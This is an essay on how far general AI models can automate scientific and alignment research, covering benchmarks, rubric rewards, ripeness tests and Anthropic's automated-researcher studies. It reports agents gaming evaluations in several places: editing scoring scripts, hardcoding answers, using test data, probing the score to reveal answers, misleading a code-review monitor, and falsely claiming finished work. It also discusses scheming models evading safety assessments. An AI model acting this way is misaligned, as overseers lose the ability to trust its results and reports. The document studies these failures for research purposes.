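FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets, because in June the research organisation Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even an answer key written by experts can be unreliable.

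A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* says that OpenAI answered more than 300 open questions in one day. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors and has withdrawn three manuscripts. The newspaper also treats the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as solved, but the introduction to Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, notes that many mathematicians criticised OpenAI's earlier claim to have solved it.

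If the 300 answers came from the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried, the model solved about 8% of them. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, from MICDE, a computing institute at the University of Michigan, reports that another effort used AI to look for formal proofs of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine, or 2.5%. It cost a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

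The 353 problems would do about equally well on the ripeness tests. Each is a precise question, a computer can check a formal proof of the answer, and nobody needs new data. A funder could have learned from the tests that the whole list was worth trying, but not which nine problems the program would solve.

The size of the search space doesn't help pick them out either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 10^2,349 possible 500-word answers, whether the question is trivial or has been open for a century.

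Structure still matters, because knowledge from other fields won't help a model invert SHA-256 if its designers really did remove every usable pattern. But training a small network on a thousand examples is now a less reliable test. If the small network fails, a general model may still succeed by using a theorem or method that the examples don't contain.

### Asking whether the evidence already exists

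In *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), Schmidt and Mahesh argue that AlphaFold is a poor template for the rest of science. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Suhas Mahesh leads AI for science at Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences. They point out that the experiments behind AlphaFold's training data took 53 years and, by one estimate, cost $21 billion, and that crystallography gives unusually repeatable results. Results in most of biology and chemistry are less repeatable because cell lines drift, chemicals contain impurities and humidity changes, so a funder couldn't quickly buy comparable data at any price.

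They expect agents to work more like a biologist looking for a drug target, who never has a perfect dataset. She combines known structures, calculations of how a molecule might fit a protein, simulations and a few laboratory tests, and judges how much to trust each.

Their account of the data problem is convincing and fits the trouble researchers have had with gene perturbation. Their hopes for agents depend on the agents revising conclusions when new evidence arrives, which current agents often fail to do. An April 2026 preprint, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents worked competently but ignored evidence they had already gathered in 68% of cases, according to R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners*. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence.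 Can we trust them with science?* describes the same failing in chemistry, where agents could run experiments with tools and had tasks such as identifying the chemicals in a mystery solution.

Schmidt and Mahesh also imagine an agent that designs 500 molecules and learns from its failed tests by morning. This would require a laboratory that can make and test 500 molecules overnight.

Their main example is Co-Scientist, which proposed the same explanation for the spread of antibiotic resistance that José Penadés's team had reached but not yet published. How impressive this is depends on what was already in print. Le Page (2025) reported in *New Scientist* that the material given to Co-Scientist included the team's 2023 paper, which had shown that the pieces of DNA involved take tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell.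 Penadés told the magazine that all the parts of the answer had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

The case is therefore good evidence that a general model can combine published findings that specialists had not combined. It is much weaker evidence that a model can do without experiments, because some of those findings came from years of experiments in the same laboratory.

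The Scientific Challenge Atlas, a public list of open problems, makes the availability of evidence a condition of entry. The University of Michigan is developing it with OpenAI and two US national laboratories. Its organisers replace the question "is there enough data?" with "is the decisive evidence already available?" and sort problems into three groups:

- Regime A needs only reasoning, such as a proof or a better analysis of old data.
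- Regime B needs a search through many candidates, using a model of the system that scientists already trust.
- Regime C needs new measurements, because existing data can't settle the answer or the models aren't good enough.

The Atlas accepts only the first two. Proposers must complete MICDE's *Problem Submission Template* (2026), giving a precise question, the form a complete answer would take and the reason no new experiment is necessary. They must also explain how an independent group could check an answer and roughly estimate the computation involved. The organisers exclude any problem whose answer could not plausibly be checked independently.

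That estimate matters because inverting SHA-256 would pass every other part of the form, even though a computer testing 10^18 messages a second would need more than 10^51 years to try every 256-bit message.

It is harder to know in advance whether the existing evidence is decisive. In 2018, nobody could be sure that the archive of protein structures held enough information to predict new ones accurately. MICDE's *The Atlas* has started with problems where this is easiest to judge. In late August 2026, it listed four, all in theoretical physics and none yet in biology or computational science. One is whether certain numbers that describe a family of geometric shapes have an upper limit.

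A model may also be unable to reliably combine the evidence that exists. SciConBench tests this with more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical research. Agents may search the web for the original studies, but the software blocks the review that answers the question, a sensible precaution after the dispute about Co-Scientist. The benchmark's paper, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?*, concludes that reliable synthesis "remains an open challenge".

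### Agents on scientific benchmarks

General models also write specialised programs. Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance) generates thousands of versions of a program and scores them. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ERA produced 14 models for forecasting Covid-19 hospital admissions that beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control. It also wrote 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-designed ones on a public leaderboard. In both cases, other people had already set up the comparison.

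In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 benchmarks from 11 scientific domains. For each benchmark, the agent got the paper, code, data and best published model, then had 12 hours and eight high-end graphics processors to improve the score. It had no access to the test data. A second agent scored the result, and a third checked for cheating.

On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published best. The most successful of the four agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, improved scores by 10.4% on average, while the one running on GPT-5.4 averaged 4.4%. The Opus agent gained 64.4% on power-grid calculations and 46.4% on images of Mars, and these two benchmarks account for more than half of its average gain. On the other 18, it averaged about 5.4%.

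Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting training settings or using a larger network. On one of the Mars tasks, the agent replaced an object detector with a more suitable one. Extra instructions on generating ideas, managing experiments and reviewing progress raised the Opus agent's average to 20.1%. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme, but rechecking half the runs with other companies' models produced the same verdicts. Stronger models were available by the time the study appeared.

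*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate engineering from scientific insight. For each of 12 problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, it compares a solution that uses no knowledge of the field with one that reproduces a published expert method. In a search for signs of new particles, these solutions scored 0.327 and 0.912, so an agent that scores 0.62 is halfway between them.

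On seven of the 12 problems, at least one of eight leading models scored higher on average than the expert method. The other five involved estimating uncertainty, inferring hidden quantities or causes, and classifying patients at sites that had supplied no training data. A director choosing one model in advance should expect fewer than seven wins, because different models did best on different problems. One model won five of the problems but didn't have the best average in any of the three fields.

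Both teams had to apply ripeness tests to find suitable problems. Zhong and colleagues screened papers against seven criteria covering data, training, baselines, evaluation and licensing. Papers that met all seven then had to pass a human check and a closer review of their code. Ten of the 497 papers, all from one track of a 2025 conference, passed every stage. Avanesyan and colleagues required each problem to have a clear mathematical score and a known way to solve it. The agents' successes can't show that the tests are obsolete, because the researchers had already removed the problems that failed the tests. The low acceptance rate also doesn't show that most science is unripe, since many of the rejected papers were about other subjects.

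Agents have done worse when they had to decide what would make a good result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results in a run on one of the questions. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but these agents used a newer Claude model than the one that did well on the 20 benchmarks.

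### The specification problem

The "specification problem" that Kohli describes, in which agents break unwritten assumptions, matters more as agents become more powerful. Suppose a team asks for the cheapest electrolyte (the material that carries ions inside a battery) that conducts well enough. A chemist would assume that it must also survive contact with the electrodes and not give off poisonous gas. An agent that optimizes only for cost and conductivity may choose one that fails both unwritten requirements.

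Zhong and colleagues ran into a version of this problem before they designed their main experiment. They gave an agent 12 tasks exactly as other researchers had published them, and it gamed the evaluation on five. It reported results for only an easy part of the test set, used test data to choose its settings, changed the scoring script, or wrote the final answers directly into its code. The published code often lacked a clear definition of the metric or a fixed split between training and test data.

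A human colleague would probably have asked about these gaps, but an agent that tries hard to raise the score may exploit them. The team then reproduced each published result, fixed the splits, hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring. The auditors found no cheating in the main experiment.

Plain language makes a question easier to ask but leaves more room for misunderstanding. Before an agent starts, a director can ask a scientist from outside the project to list everything that would make an answer useless, then have the team turn as many of these as possible into automatic checks.

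People also still have to choose the question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of solid-state batteries, where specialists have to judge which obstacle limits the batteries most and what equipment is available to test candidates before they turn to AI. If the electrolyte isn't the main obstacle, even a perfectly specified search for a better electrolyte will achieve little.

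### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

For many scientific questions, nobody can write an automatic check. Some developers instead use rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a research plan might include a control group, a sample size and a discussion of other explanations.

During training, the model writes several plans for the same goal. A second model, the judge, scores each plan against the rubric, and training makes plans like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the rubric has ten equally weighted items, each item a plan meets adds 0.1 to its score, so the model can learn from partial success before anyone has run an experiment.

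Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a program to extract research goals and rubrics from published papers. They then trained a language model to write plans, using a frozen copy of the original model to judge them. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of the machine-learning goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics. The study doesn't show that following the preferred plans leads to better science.

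A judge that only reads an answer can also miss what Avanesyan and colleagues call "silent failures". For example, a program that seems to recognise a disease in brain scans may instead be recognising which hospital's scanner made the image. Its report can look excellent, and only a test on scans from a new hospital will expose the mistake. A rubric could include an item about such a test, but only if somebody anticipated the problem.

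Rubrics drawn from published papers could also penalize an agent for reaching a correct conclusion that the paper missed. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) uses such rubrics to evaluate agents on 40 tasks from ten fields, with each task based on a paper that the agent can't see. The problem matters more in training than in evaluation, because the model would learn to repeat the kind of result that experts already expect.

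Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind sees a related problem with scores of any kind. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument that models learn from the gap between prediction and result, and that Einstein had almost no such gap to work from. Newton's physics fitted nearly every measurement, and astronomers had blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A program rewarded for reducing error might also have proposed a planet. This argument rests on one historical case, and few of the problems a funder considers require such a fundamental new theory.

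When the true result will take years to arrive, a judge can score the investigation instead. In *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads the record of an agent's work without knowing whether the final answer was right. The judge scores six abilities, including how well the agent considered alternatives, supported its claims with evidence and corrected its mistakes. This could catch an agent that ignores its own experiments, but a careful investigation can still reach the wrong answer.

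The company Apodex collected 423 important problems from across industry and released 20 of them as tasks, some of which await future evidence. In one task, the agent predicts new uses for existing drugs. Access to a specialised set of biomedical tools and data raised the average score of GPT-5.5 by 2.5 points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.6. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a general model still benefits from an environment built for the problem.

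### When trying costs less than predicting

A general model also lets a team try a problem before deciding whether it is ripe. At the $300 assumed for an Erdős problem, trying all five of the director's problems would cost $1,500, probably less than a week of a specialist's time. A failed attempt is weak evidence of how next year's model will do, but the team can repeat it cheaply.

The physicist Matthew Schwartz spent the summer of 2026 looking for "Claude-shaped" problems, which suit Claude's wide knowledge and skill at coding and mathematics. He reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. The work produced a toolkit that computed 30 complex integrals in particle physics, including 15 that nobody had calculated before.

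Many of the results were technically correct but uninteresting. An ecologist told Schwartz that colleagues would probably be unimpressed by one finding, then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz could judge Claude's claims in his own field, but he admits that he tended to just agree with them in fields he didn't know.

Checking can therefore cost far more than the attempt. If an agent returns 20 plausible answers to each of the five problems, and an expert needs a day to check each answer, the $1,500 trial creates 100 days of work. If Lean or another program can do the checking, the director can run the trial and skip most of the other tests. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each experiment in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. A director in that field still has to judge beforehand whether the necessary evidence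 exists, and limit the agent to as many answers as the laboratory can afford to test.

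## Applying the tests to alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and some alignment researchers hope to hand most of the work over to AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described his team's plan to train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He now leads a team at Anthropic with a similar aim. Whether the plan is sensible depends partly on which kinds of alignment research pass the ripeness tests.

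### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same scale. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks because experts reliably agree on whether somebody has succeeded. Deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy because reasonable experts may disagree. Like Simon's ill-structured problems, a fuzzy task can contain crisp parts.

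Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as telling whether a photo contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so collecting more judgements doesn't help.

Four kinds of alignment work show how widely the results of the tests can vary:

- Reducing sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth.
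- Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are.
- Formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has some property.
- Judging whether a new model is safe overall.

| Test | Reducing sycophancy | Weak-to-strong training | Formal guarantees | Judging overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
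| Input, output and score | Training method in, benchmark scores out | Weak model's labels in, accuracy out | Formal statement in, proof out | Evidence in, probability out, with no answer to score it against |
| Search space | Vast: any training program | Vast: any training program | Vast: any proof | Not mainly a search |
| Structure to learn | Yes, since small changes often help a little | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, in many areas of mathematics | Unknown |
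| Right objective | Partly, since benchmarks are proxies | Partly, since small models replace superhuman ones | Only if the statement captures what people want | No agreed measure |
| Data or simulator | Public benchmarks, small open models | Labelled datasets, small open models | Lean, but few statements about alignment | Tests on models that may differ from the new one |
| Cost of a check | About half an hour of training, then the benchmarks | Under two hours of training, then a test | Often seconds for the proof, much longer for the statement | Possibly a catastrophe |

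Formal guarantees do well on checking because Lean can verify a proof. But to prove that a model never helps anyone make a poison, a team would first have to define "helps" and "poison" in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. With a filter on the output, the team could prove that the system never prints any of 10,000 listed chemical names, yet the model could still describe a recipe without naming the chemical. A program could do much of the proving, but people would still have to decide which statements were worth proving.

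### Scoring weak-to-strong training

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak" is the small model's accuracy. "Strong" is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "achieved" is its accuracy after training on the small model's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 81%, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the larger model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it did with correct labels.

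The gap needs to be fairly wide for the score to be reliable. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 81% is uncertain by about 1.2 points. That makes the PGR uncertain by about 0.04 if the gap is 30 points, but by about 0.6 if the gap is 2 points.

A more serious limitation is that calculating a PGR requires correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman system may not have. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), which applies the idea to image recognition, acknowledges that superintelligent models don't exist yet and that its simulations leave a "significant gap" to the real problem. A high PGR is therefore evidence about a small-scale imitation of the problem.

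### Agents that optimise the score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to raise the PGR. The models' task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The weak model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the strong one had four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

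Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model labeled most confidently, and then on all the examples in smaller steps. This method reached 0.68.

The agents worked far more hours than the two researchers, so the comparison isn't one of equal effort. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the test score each time. With enough attempts, some methods will score well by luck, so their score of 0.97 is probably a little too high.

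The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and so had little need for the weak model's labels.
- On programming problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

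Running a program to check it, though normally sensible, defeated the purpose of this experiment, which was meant to imitate a situation where supervisors have no such check. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers then tested whether two of the agents' methods worked on other tasks. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out enough of what the larger model knew, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and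 data they work with.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. It covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, the team picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

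Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it can't change its explanation afterwards.
3. A separate model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
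4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents.

A method's score on each benchmark is the percentage by which it narrows the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is a root of their product. A method that scores 80% on two benchmarks and zero on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean gives some protection against Goodhart's law, since an agent can't succeed by exploiting one weak benchmark. When the team let the agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

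The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own honest answers. One way is to ask a question without pressure, then train the model to give the same answer when the user pushes for a different one.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The team then used Petri, a tool in which one model creates difficult situations and another judges how the tested model behaves. The chosen methods reduced almost every failure in these tests as well, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

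### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the 30 resulting ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

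The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts at each failure. Luck also tends to inflate the highest of 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so even a fairly inefficient search could be good value.

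In a further test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. This suggests that the agents need little help choosing a method once somebody has defined the failure and how to measure it, though it doesn't show that they could have chosen the ten failures themselves.

The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Eight tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans, and one planned to defend a banned technique as "a generic pressure pattern". The team detected no cheating in the winning methods, but the 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that its monitor missed.

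### What the study leaves open

The methods may have made the models worse at other things. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen and colleagues report that the models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A team that wanted to use one of the methods would first need to run a larger test.

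Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They describe their benchmarks as proxies for what a model does in real use, and warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A model that does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without a problem, but in a million conversations a day it would fail about ten times.

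They also ran an early trial on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had been optimising the Petri score, so the trial is weaker evidence about failures that Petri doesn't test for.

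### Why overall safety is harder to judge

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. This yields an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, the plan could still produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

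One reason is that nobody can measure alignment directly. Developers can't safely give a powerful model a chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models. Judging how much these reveal about the powerful model is a fuzzy task.

The evidence is also correlated, and agents with the same training may well share assumptions that nobody has noticed. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing it in a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption about how scheming models behave, which would make them all miss it. The chance of missing it is then at least one in 20. Even if each study were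 correct about its own experiment, the combined estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly 500,000.

People's judgement of research can be wrong for a long time, too. Most 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is about.

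Physicists eventually gave up the aether because they could keep running experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes in this way, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but indirect, and the direct test, giving it to a patient, may kill them. A company that trains AI to make money can start with simulated trades, move on to real ones and survive some losses. The most direct test of a superintelligent system's alignment is to release it, and if it fails there may be no second attempt.

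None of Wei's five conditions covers this problem. A check can be fast and accurate and still be one that nobody should run.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument about future systems rather than a measurement, though they cite some current failures. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes AI systems that oversell their work, mostly on harder tasks. These examples show that agents produce misleading work, but because testers caught it, the examples are weaker evidence that future errors will escape careful reviewers.

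### The case for starting with what people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating this work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Did a clear measure improve? | Reducing sycophancy, raising the PGR |
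| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a model deceives, checking a proof |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Defining "agency", assembling the case that a model is safe |

He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements often last for generations. He expects making superintelligence safe to take some conceptual work. But he argues that if agents could do experimental work as well as the best human researchers, they could do a great deal of it to improve how people evaluate everything else.

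Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. They could then ask physicists from other fields to reach those results with the model's help, using different methods for catching its mistakes. String theorists already know the answers, so they could see which methods worked. Researchers could also insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

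A similar approach could show how well a model handles problems that nobody can grade. Researchers train it on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which they can grade. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well at difficulty 3, which they can't grade. Carlsmith accepts that this fails if the model is deliberately manipulating the results, so researchers have to detect or prevent such scheming first.

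Leike is optimistic largely because he thinks evaluating research is easier than producing it. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that his field only has to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that researchers can trust to do it. That model could then work on aligning superintelligence. He writes that alignment researchers should be able to follow the work of a human-level system because this is "our domain of expertise after all".

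He also points out that researchers have made several parts of the field measurable, including weak-to-strong training and the behaviour of released models. He thinks decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if people kept making those decisions. But he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

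### Where the two sides differ

Both sides expect agents to do well at tasks with a reliable score, and accept that judging overall safety has no such score. They disagree about whether people will notice when an agent's work is wrong, and whether success on tasks people can check is good evidence of how agents will do on tasks people can't check.

The Anthropic studies partly support Leike on the first question. Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But they had a test set with correct answers, which a safety assessment lacks. They also expect that if developers reward only results, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

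The amount of work also matters. If a person needed an hour to check each of the 1,601 methods in the later study, the job would take 40 weeks at 40 hours a week. With a good benchmark, people can skip most of this work and read only the ten methods that score highest.

Bowkis and colleagues add that crisp tasks contain many small fuzzy ones. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. A reader can follow every line of the agent's report and still not notice that the agent never tried a particular situation.

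The two studies give mixed evidence on the second question. The methods for the ten failures worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the weak-to-strong method made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Neither step is comparable to the step from today's models to a superhuman system. Charlie Griffin thinks much depends on whether AI improves gradually. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, results from one are more likely to hold for the next.

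The two sides propose similar experiments, which could settle part of their disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them with its own agents. Suppose the first team hides 20 errors and each reviewer finds 16. If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, two reviewers should together miss about one error. If they all miss the same four, adding reviewers won't help, and the Institute's concern about shared blind spots looks much stronger. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so a good result would be only mildly reassuring.

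### Which parts pass, and whether they need a general model

Reducing a measured failure passes the tests if the team uses several benchmarks and keeps one hidden from the agents. Weak-to-strong training passes as an experiment on small models, but the problem it imitates fails because nobody would have the correct labels. Finding proofs also passes the tests, but choosing what to prove doesn't.

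Judging whether a model is safe overall fails two of the tests, because the problem lacks a clear objective and the answers are hard to check. Some parts of the problem still pass, and the most useful of these is probably the search for evidence of danger. One confirmed case of a model hiding its aims shows there is a problem, and people can examine that case closely. Finding nothing, even in a thousand tests, doesn't prove that a model is safe, so a funder could pay for AI agents that look for failures without relying on them to declare a model safe.

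A narrow system could do some of this work. A program like AlphaProof could search for proofs once someone had written the statements, and ordinary optimisation software could adjust the settings of a known training method. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods belonged to the same family, so a search within that family might have achieved much of the same improvement, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

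Some evidence suggests that a general model adds more than that. In single runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey of published research and 20.7% without it. A narrow optimiser can't read papers, so it wouldn't have this benefit. After early trials, Wen and colleagues preferred agents to an evolutionary search that uses only the scores, because an agent can read the training records, find out why a run failed and fix it. Petri also needs general models to invent its situations and judge the results.

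When a narrow optimiser is enough for the problem, it has a safety advantage over an agent. Both can exploit a flawed score, but the optimiser can't write a misleading account of its method to get past a reviewer.
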